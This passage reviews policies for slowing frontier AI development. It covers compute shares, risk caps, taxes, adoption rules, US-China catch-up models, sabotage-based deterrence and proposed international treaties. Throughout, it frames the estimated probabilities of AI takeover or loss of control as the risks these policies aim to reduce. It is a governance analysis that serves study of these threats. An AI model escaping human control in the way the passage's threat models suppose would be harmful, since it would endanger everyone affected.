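The forecasts are the weakest part of the proposal. Assessors have no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so two competent assessors could give very different answers. The AI Futures Project says METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates of the kind this rule would need. Companies would press assessors for low figures, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares apply equally to everyone, and auditors can check them against records, which makes that kind of abuse easier to detect.

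### Early delay or late delay

The AI Futures Project thinks a month of delay is worth more near the end of takeoff than near the beginning, because by then haste is more dangerous and smarter AI systems are available to help with safety research and government. This is one of its main reasons for preferring a risk cap to fixed shares of compute.

Gan calculates that delaying early is usually better than delaying late. Safety knowledge gained early protects every later model, and waiting adds little risk while the existing models are fairly harmless. Near the end, little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the company is using a very dangerous model throughout the delay. In his main scenario, a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety works best at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

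The best time to pause moves to month 9.2 if safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies at the end. Waiting until then lowers the risk by only about three percentage points more than pausing at the start. Either condition alone makes almost no difference.

Gan's result is weaker evidence against late delay than it seems. As in his racing model, he sets the productivity of safety research to match an assumed benefit from a pause at the start, which builds in the value of early research. AI also makes capability research ten times faster by the end of takeoff, but makes safety research at most three times more productive in this comparison. If AI helped both equally, late delay would look better. The disagreement is about how well lessons from weaker models will apply to stronger ones, which nobody has measured.

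Starting early also has practical advantages. A government that waits may change its mind, or it may recognise the Automated Coder only after companies have built something more dangerous. Early limits would give auditors practice and set a precedent. But they slow progress towards the Automated Coder more than they lengthen the takeoff period, which is a drawback if most of the danger comes later.

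The AI Futures Project's staff agree that strict limits should begin around when the Automated Coder arrives, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would be useful today, but all support a moderate trial now and particularly recommend a minimum safety share of 5% to 20%.

### Changing the price of compute

A tax on compute would need fewer inspectors inside companies, but its effect on safety is uncertain. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance improves a company's chance of winning the race. The odds that it avoids a disaster are proportional to

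(safety compute)^α × (performance compute)^(−θβ)

α measures how strongly safety responds to compute, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises.

Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a company doubles the amounts it uses for safety and for performance. Its odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the gain in performance lowers them more than the gain in safety raises them. If θ is 0.5, they rise by 19%. Real companies would not double both amounts exactly, but when Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for identical competitors, they found the same threshold. More expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

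A government could also subsidise the company it trusts most. A large enough subsidy makes the race very safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company has room to be careful. A smaller subsidy to a company that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often reduces safety, because the rivals cut precautions to keep up. If the cautious company is cautious because it fears a disaster more, subsidising its less cautious rival can even be safer, since the cautious company will not sacrifice as much safety to compete.

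Jensen and colleagues tested these claims with many sets of numerical values but did not prove them. Their model also doesn't represent time, so it shows how prices affect safety but not how long they would delay development. The large-subsidy result depends on the prize being worth the same whenever someone wins it. A subsidised company that also wants powerful AI sooner might use its advantage to develop it faster.

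### Slowing adoption instead of development

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might prove disastrous. Each industry can switch to the new technology, which improves faster than the old one, but some can't switch back if a disaster happens. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely, so it is better to start with the industries where misuse would do the least damage and adopt the technology later in the others.

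In their example, society initially sees a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimate falls to about 8%. With these and other assumed numbers, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because it increases the damage a disaster could do and reduces what society loses by waiting a short time. The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), specifies that this holds when the damage is large.

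In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they ignore much of the harm to others. The two economists propose taxes on use that differ by industry, or a "regulatory sandbox" that allows unrestricted use in low-risk industries and bans it elsewhere until a set date. A single tax for all industries usually isn't enough, because the most harmful uses can also be the most profitable.

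Such rules would not directly slow a company's internal research, where the danger of losing control of AI may first arise. They could also conflict with rules that do slow it. For example, requiring companies to use 70% of their compute to serve outside customers slows development, but it also encourages them to sell more AI. A government that used both approaches could direct the extra compute towards low-risk industries.

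The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how widely it uses the technology. If people discover problems mainly by using AI, slower adoption would also delay that learning.

### Turning a proposal into law

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require pacing today with little preparation, though it accepts that some measures may need Congress. A commenter on the project's post disagreed, arguing that no federal law mentions compute allocation or capability limits and that courts would probably resist stretching emergency powers to cover them. Writing rules often takes 12 to 24 months after a law passes, followed by lawsuits. The commenter estimated that the whole process would take four to six years, so if it began in August 2026, it would end between 2030 and 2032. All of the project's median dates for the Automated Coder are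 earlier than that, except perhaps the latest.

Others replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. These precedents suggest a government could act quickly after an AI disaster, but a speed limit is meant to prevent one. A bill drafted in advance would at least shorten the delay if a smaller incident changed opinion.

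Auditors' access is another legal gap. All four options rely on auditors inside companies, but METR is there by invitation, and a company could withdraw it if an audit threatened to stop its training. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and auditors of AI companies would need something similar. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect AI to be harder to regulate effectively than earlier new technologies, and many attempts to regulate those failed. Regulators would depend on the companies for expertise, which would make it easier for the companies to shape the rules in their favour.

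No jurisdiction appears to have enacted any of the four options. The closest American laws deal with safety procedures and disclosure. California's SB 53 requires companies to regularly summarize catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, and New York's RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services oversight of frontier AI, as another commenter on the AI Futures Project's post points out. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

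A disclosure law lets a company develop AI as fast as it likes, provided it files its reports. Such a law could slow the company slightly by making it spend time on assessments, or by revealing a danger that alarms its customers or investors. It could also make it easier to introduce a risk cap later, because assessors would need the same information about internal use that California now collects.

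## Rivalry between the United States and China

A national limit on the pace of AI development binds only the developers of the country that passes it. If the United States slowed its companies down, Chinese developers could continue at their full pace. How long an American government could keep the limit would depend on how quickly the Chinese developers caught up.

Two measures of the gap are easy to confuse. The lead is how long ago the front-runner had the capability that its nearest rival has now. Catch-up time is how long the rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability if the front-runner stopped. They differ because of diffusion, the progress a follower gains by copying, stealing or reading the leader's work, or by distilling the leader's models (training a model on the outputs of a better one). A leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy, so the follower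 slows down as it gets closer.

### Estimates of the American lead

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. It expects catching up to take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Both figures are the staff's judgement.

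The closest published measurement of the American lead is Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. Chinese developers make many of the strongest open-weight models, so this gap is a rough proxy for the lead. Benchmark tuning may inflate these models' scores, and the true gap is also wider if American companies hold back better models than Chinese companies do. Catch-up time is even harder to measure because it requires working out how much of China's progress depends on American work.

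### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that both develop AI. It fits the model to the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the model cannot confirm them, but it shows what else would have to be true if those estimates were right.

In the simplest version, the leader stops and the follower closes the gap, *G*, at the rate

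*a* + δ*G*

where *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and δ (delta) is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, then

lead = *G*/(*a* + δ*G*)

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/δ

where *u* = δ*G*/*a*, the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt.

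For example, if the lead is 6 months and catching up takes 12, *u* must be about 3.9. Diffusion then closes 13% of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research closes another 3.4% of the original gap. The follower's initial pace would close the whole gap in six months, but diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. The follower closes the first half of the gap in 3.8 months and the second half in 8.2. Without diffusion, it would need more than 29 months to catch up through its own research.

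The table shows how much of the follower's initial progress must come from diffusion if catching up takes 12 months.

| Lead | Catch-up time divided by lead | Progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 58% |

The AI Futures Project's estimates therefore imply that China gets well over half of its progress from American work. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates during takeoff, the share is 81%. The follower's own research then amounts to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. That seems low for a country with several large AI companies, so a year may be too long.

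A follower that does more of its own research catches up sooner from the same distance behind. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would take 7.6 months to catch up if 41% of its progress came from diffusion. It would take 6 months if none did, and 4.4 months if it also had as much compute as the leader.

### What a slower leader gives up

A leader that slows down instead of stopping may keep its lead indefinitely. If the leader in the example with a six-month lead halves its speed, the gap shrinks towards 37% of its original size and levels off, because the follower has less to copy and also slows to half speed. This fits the AI Futures Project's argument that American limits would slow China too, by leaving Chinese companies with weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

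The leader's catch-up time still falls from 12 months towards 6.8, so it has less time to stop completely if it later finds a serious danger. If the leader slows below the speed of the follower's own research, about a fifth of the leader's original speed in this example, the follower eventually overtakes it.

In Gan's full model, the leader must devote at least 0.85% of its compute to capability research to keep its lead until it finishes the takeoff period. The 5% share that the AI Futures Project proposed for American companies is well above this minimum, but the common rule in Gan's model of racing companies allows only 0.06%. At that share, the follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months, so one country could not safely adopt the rule alone if being overtaken would be disastrous.

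Temporarily losing the lead might not be disastrous. Gan also considers a follower that races while the leader pauses for 36 months. The follower overtakes after a year, but the leader restarts and still finishes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nothing to copy, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability. A temporary loss of the lead matters most if a country could use AI from the middle of the takeoff period to gain a lasting advantage.

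### Domestic slowdowns that raise the global risk

A rival's AI can also cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. In Gan's two-country model, the follower races regardless of what the leader does and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If both countries go at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%, compared with 75% when he considers only the leader. Both figures are for the illustrative scenario he also uses in his domestic models.

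The table shows what happens when only the leader slows down. "From the leader" and "from the follower" are the chances that each country's AI causes the first catastrophe. They may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Leader's policy | Global risk | From the leader | From the follower | Global risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
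| 5% of compute for capability, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Age limit on research models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

If the follower is ignored, the age limit cuts the leader's own risk from 75% to 68%, and the cap cuts it to 65%. When the follower is also racing, both measures raise the global risk above that of an unrestricted race. They slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to almost catch up. The world then has two sets of very dangerous systems, one backed by much weaker safety research. Fixed shares of compute do less of this harm because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

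This result depends on Gan's strong assumption, made in every column but the last, that when one country finishes the takeoff period, the danger from the other ends too, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the rival. That gives the leader a safety reason to finish quickly. If both countries carry on to the end instead, the cap leaves the risk at 99% and the age limit lowers it slightly, so neither raises the risk. But in that case almost nothing the leader does alone makes the world safe.

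The follower's safety research matters far more in that case. Under a rule that puts 7.7% of the leader's compute into capability research and 25% into safety, the global risk is 90%. It falls to 51% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and to 35% if the follower keeps its slower rate but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if other cooperation fails, and would make whoever reaches superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. Gan's model leaves out the possibility that sharing safety research also helps a rival country build better AI.

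Gan's risk cap is more rigid than the AI Futures Project's. The project would loosen the American cap if China sped up and tighten it if China adopted similar rules. It estimates that a cap could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%, assuming the United States stays ahead of China throughout. A cap that responds to the rival would avoid some of the harm in the table, though the government would have to know how fast China was advancing.

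### Export controls, distillation and theft

A country can also gain time by slowing its rival. Export controls on advanced chips reduce the rival's own research, while better security and limits on distillation reduce diffusion. Gan estimates how much each could lengthen the leader's safest possible pause.

| Change | Catch-up time | Longest pause that keeps the lead | Global risk after that pause |
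|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Half the growth in the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months | 13.4 months | 24% |
| A 25% cut in the speed of the follower's own research | 13.5 months | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Half as much diffusion | 14.9 months | 15.2 months | 18% |

Security looks like the better investment only because Gan halves diffusion but cuts the follower's own speed by a quarter. Equal percentage cuts have similar effects when the lead is half the catch-up time. In the simple version, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the lead is 8 months, a 10% cut in the follower's own research adds 0.8 months and a 10% cut in diffusion adds only 0.4. If the lead is 4 months, those figures are reversed. Because the lead is uncertain, it is hard to know which policy would help more. Gan also leaves out what the policies cost and whether governments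 could carry them out.

Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In Gan's model, such sales would help the follower catch up sooner by speeding up its own research. Controls may also become less effective, because better algorithms will eventually let developers build very powerful AI on widely available hardware.

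Theft could make all these calculations irrelevant. Diffusion is gradual in Gan's model, but a rival whose spies copied the weights of the leader's newest AI system would have that system immediately. The rival would still need chips to run it and researchers who could improve it. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a capable state, so if the United States raced to build superhuman AI, China could steal it soon afterwards. It suggests that developing capability more slowly, while improving security as fast as possible, might leave the United States with a larger lead by the time AI becomes superhuman.

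That argument applies best when security is improving quickly. If companies slow down while security stays poor, China catches up through its own research and can still steal the next model.

### A national project to win

Some Americans want their government to develop AI faster. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

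Rendall and colleagues criticise the best-known argument for such a race, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He believed that superintelligence would give its owner decisive power and could let a dictatorship rule permanently. If China kept going whatever the United States did, American restraint would affect only who built it first. He also thought a large lead would help with safety, because the United States could use part of it to work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) at the most dangerous stage. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

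Gan's model supports part of this argument. A leader that uses its whole 12-month lead to pause and do safety research cuts the global risk from 80% to 29%, and a larger lead allows a longer pause. But a government that kept racing to stay a year ahead would get none of this reduction in risk.

How much a country should fear falling behind also depends on how dangerous it thinks speed is. Suppose an American thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as an AI takeover, and that racing guarantees an American victory while slowing down gives China some chance of winning. In the AI Futures Project's example figures, the risk of takeover is 75% at full speed and 40% with a cap. Racing then gives a 25% chance of a good outcome, and slowing down gives 60% multiplied by the chance that America still wins, so slowing down is better if China's chance of winning is below 58%. If the risk is instead 10%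 at full speed and 5% with a cap, slowing down is better only if China's chance is below about 5%. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control therefore has good reason to fear falling behind more.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because the more decisive superintelligence would be, the more reason there is to race and the more dangerous racing becomes. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, China has a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. Racing also leaves less time to make AI controllable. If the project succeeds, it concentrates so much power in the American government that it could produce a dictator.

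The prediction of war is the least certain part of this reply. China would go to war only if it believed that the project was about to succeed and preferred a conflict with a nuclear power to coming second. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. China could still race even if the argument that racing is dangerous is sound, so *The Manhattan Trap* makes a stronger case for an agreement than for an American halt without one.

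Aschenbrenner's plan does not settle how the United States would make China follow its safety rules after winning the race. Rendall and colleagues point out that it would have to intimidate China into accepting them or disarm it without unacceptable losses. They add that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned. Espionage could also make any American advantage short-lived. Research on hostile technology races suggests that a large lead may even make the follower more reckless.

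### Deterrence by threatening a rival's projects

A state could also threaten to wreck any rival project that came close to superintelligence. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks and could go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat would stop either side from trying to dominate the other.

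Rendall and colleagues quote the three as fearing that officials in a race would accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Deterrence would remove some of that pressure without a treaty, since each state could threaten sabotage on its own. Barnett and Scher's ratings partly support this, with a lower risk of losing control under sabotage than under a national project, but an equally high risk of war.

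The threat works only if a state can tell in time that its rival is making a bid for superintelligence. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. METR could make only a rough estimate of Anthropic's pace, even with access to the company's internal data, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the second half of the capability scale takes only about three months, so a state that waits for clear evidence may have only weeks to act. If it acts on weak evidence, it may attack an ordinary commercial project.

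The attack also has to work, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, though they note that experts disagree. Bombing a data centre would do more damage, but copies of the model and the researchers' knowledge could survive elsewhere.

The hardest question is whether a state would carry out its threat. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argue that mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat is therefore least believable early on, when sabotage could still delay a rival for a long time, and becomes most believable when hardly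 any time is left.

A threat that fails could be more dangerous than no threat at all. Secret cyberattacks could disable a country's defences without its knowledge, so in a crisis both sides might think they could win a war. Fear of a sudden attack could also tempt leaders to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, as a precedent. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed.

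Much of this fear assumes that superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons, for example by finding every submarine or stopping every missile. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. If leaders agreed with him, they would have less reason to strike first or to race. But even if he is right, it would be dangerous for leaders to believe that a first strike could succeed.

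### Acting first for fear of losing

Deterrence assumes that the prospect of disaster makes states careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan argues that it may have no such effect in a race to AGI. His model has two players, and each must decide whether to deploy first. The system has a value *V* to whoever controls it and works safely with probability π. If it fails, it costs each player *D*. Deploying it costs the leader *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the value if it is safe. The expected payoffs are

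leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The loss (1 − π)*D* appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a player compares them. If the follower gets nothing, leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where a player prefers to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so.

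For example, if π is 0.5, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, the suicide region runs from *V* = 20 to *V* = 120. If the system is worth 60, a player's expected payoff is −30 if it deploys first, compared with −50 if the rival does. If *D* rises to 1,000, the top of the region rises to 1,020, but a player still prefers leading to following once *V* exceeds 20. A worse catastrophe therefore lowers the expected payoff of deploying without reducing the pressure to deploy.

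Tan contrasts the AGI race he describes with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can normally expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. In that AGI race, holding back offers no protection because the rival deploys instead.

The argument is most open to challenge at that last step. Suppose the rival would deploy only with probability *q*, and that both players get 0 if neither deploys. With the original numbers, waiting is worth −50*q*, so it beats deploying first if *q* is below 60%. If *D* is 1,000, deploying first is worth −480 and waiting is worth −500*q*, so waiting is better if *q* is below 96%. Once there is a reasonable chance that the rival will wait, a greater catastrophe does make a player more careful. Tan also assumes that AI becomes safer with more research time, which would make waiting together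 better still.

This explains why Tan disagrees with an earlier RAND Corporation study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game like the stag hunt. Tan replies that their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing and expect the rival to go ahead. The two results can both be right, depending on whether a rival's deployment is still in doubt.

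A player feels more pressure to deploy first if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 40%. In the original example, deploying first now lowers its chance of losing 100 by 10 percentage points, which exactly covers its cost of 10. It would therefore rather deploy a system of almost no value than let the rival go first. Tan calls this added incentive the saviour premium. It grows with *D*, so the people most worried about a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry, and each side may believe that it is the more careful one.

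Tan expects a limited AI disaster to change little, because it would raise people's estimate of *D* without making second place more attractive. It could even speed up a race between players who each trust only themselves. But if the disaster convinced each side that the other would now hold back, it would lower *q*, and restraint could become the better choice.

Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. A regulator could make a developer forfeit a deposit of 2*D* if it deployed AI without an independent safety certificate. But no authority could collect that deposit from the United States or China, and Tan accepts that nobody could afford a deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. The players could instead share the prize. In the original example, the leader would wait as long as is best for both only if the follower received about 45% of the value.

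### Whether China is racing

All of these strategies become more attractive if China is determined to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. In public at least, China does not talk or act as though it were racing the United States to superintelligence. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" created almost all of the story of such a race. Technology companies, which gain from lighter regulation at home, do much of the lobbying. The sale of H200 chips suggests that the American government does not consistently act as though it were in a race either.

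This evidence is limited because a secret programme would not show up in public statements, and by October 2025 NBC News was reporting that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The companies' interest in exaggerating the threat is a reason to check their claims, which may still be true.

China could also limit American restraint without aiming for superintelligence. A country that only wants competitive commercial AI can stay a few months behind the frontier by copying it. If the leader stops, ordinary commercial research may be enough to close the gap eventually, though it would probably take longer than a state-led sprint. The estimate of about a year applies if China keeps pushing. If China slowed down in response to American limits, the United States would have more time.

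Rendall and colleagues warn that if the United States races when China isn't racing, China may feel compelled to start. But if it slows down and China turns out to be racing, the United States loses some or all of its lead. The AI Futures Project responds that the United States could speed up again to stay ahead if Chinese dominance became imminent. In the meantime, American limits would test whether China was willing to do the same, and would give officials practice that could help with a later agreement. This works only if the government notices China's progress early enough and is willing to reverse its policy. If China could catch up faster than the project assumes, there would be little room for delay.

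## Agreements between states to limit the pace

A government can slow its own developers and hope that its rival follows, or the two can agree on limits in advance. The usual objection to an agreement is that each side would gain by breaking it. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when that objection fails.

### When both sides would choose a pause

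Roussel and colleagues model two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, that each choose once between pausing and racing to superintelligence. If a state that paused gets there first, it does so safely. If a state that raced gets there first, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers.

A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability

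*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses adds 0.15 to its lead in capability, Δ (delta). A smaller σ (sigma) makes a given lead more decisive.

Suppose that the states are level, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1. Racing against a rival that pauses then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas give each state these payoffs:

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Both race | Pause while rival races |
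|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When *C* is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. When *C* is 5, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other does. When *C* is 10, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races, because racing too would add too much danger.

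A higher cost, *C*, also means that a state can pause with less confidence that its rival will do the same. If *C* is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will. If *C* is 5, it needs to be only 20% sure.

The choice changes at two thresholds for each state. Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

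and the best reply to a rival that races when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

For the Laggard, *P* is its own, smaller chance of winning. The table gives all four thresholds for the example and three variations on it.

| Case | Frontrunner, if rival pauses | Frontrunner, if rival races | Laggard, if rival pauses | Laggard, if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
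| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Less decisive lead (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 | 0 | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.4 |

In the last case, the Frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races, which raises the Laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Above 3.56 both pause, and neither needs to trust the other, because the Frontrunner would pause whatever the Laggard did. A large lead therefore makes it harder to persuade the Laggard to pause, but makes a pause more stable once the Laggard is persuaded.

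When *W* is 1, a threshold of 1.59 means a state will pause only if it considers the drop from second place to catastrophe at least 1.59 times as large as the drop from first place to second. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as an AI takeover puts *C* at 0 and will always want to race against a level rival. The model also assumes that both states have the same *C*. If they differ and one state puts *C* at 1, that state races, and a level rival will pause only if its own *C* is at least 8.86.

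The model makes pausing look too attractive in one respect, because it assumes that two states that pause still get superintelligence, with no danger and no loss from the delay. If waiting halved the value of a mutual pause to 0.25, evenly matched rivals would prefer it to racing only if *C* were above about 3.6.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Concern has spread, but a government can be concerned and still estimate that *C* is below the threshold. The evidence also provides little information about China.

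### Three ways to write the limit

Two governments that both want a pause must still agree on its terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt based on training compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes a deal that lets capability keep rising to a shared ceiling. A third approach is to replace the competitors with a single multinational project. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the best-known example, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes it in a review of proposed treaties.

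| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The US and China, then as many countries as possible | The US and China, then all countries with major AI programmes or part of the chip supply chain | States that join the project |
| Limit | A cap on training compute and bans on some research | A shared capability ceiling that rises, then stops for several years | No advanced AI outside the project |
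| Decisions | A US–China Executive Council that can admit others | Each country regulates its own companies, and governments bargain over disputes | The joint institution |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects | Destruction of new data centres if the deal collapses | Members ban all other projects |
| Outsiders | Incentives to join, then pressure | A share of the benefits if they follow the rules | No share of the benefits unless they join |

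### A halt based on training compute

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. Their proposed treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

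A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the upper limit in 23 days and the lower one in under six hours. Developers had already gone well over the upper limit by 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models that are safe, but developers could not train new ones with that much computation.

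A fixed limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a legal training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 8 × 10^24 now, twice as much as DeepSeek-R1 used. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes breaches harder to detect. That ban would be harder to write than the compute limit, because a method that reduces the compute needed to train a harmless model may do the same for a dangerous one.

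The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which could change the limits. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly. An earlier version of their proposal had a highly centralised international authority, but the 2025 version leaves most compliance checking to the main powers and their existing intelligence services. A council of two can easily deadlock, but the ban would presumably stay in force if it did, so a deadlock would do less harm than under a treaty that needed new decisions to remain safe.

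The treaty eventually has to cover everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They expect most other countries to join once the two leaders have, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. They also list the drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead, everyone would forgo some benefits, inspections could leak secrets, and the powers needed for enforcement could help an authoritarian government. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

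### A ceiling that rises

Plan A is a recommendation written as a story. An American president facing rapid AI progress in 2028 or 2029 offers China a deal, and both countries pause training new models while they negotiate. In the early 2030s, companies resume training under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together at the same rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the countries pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They use these systems to work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project puts its arrival in 2030 without the deal.

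In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, says the second pause could continue indefinitely if researchers hadn't solved alignment. He and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it did happen, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

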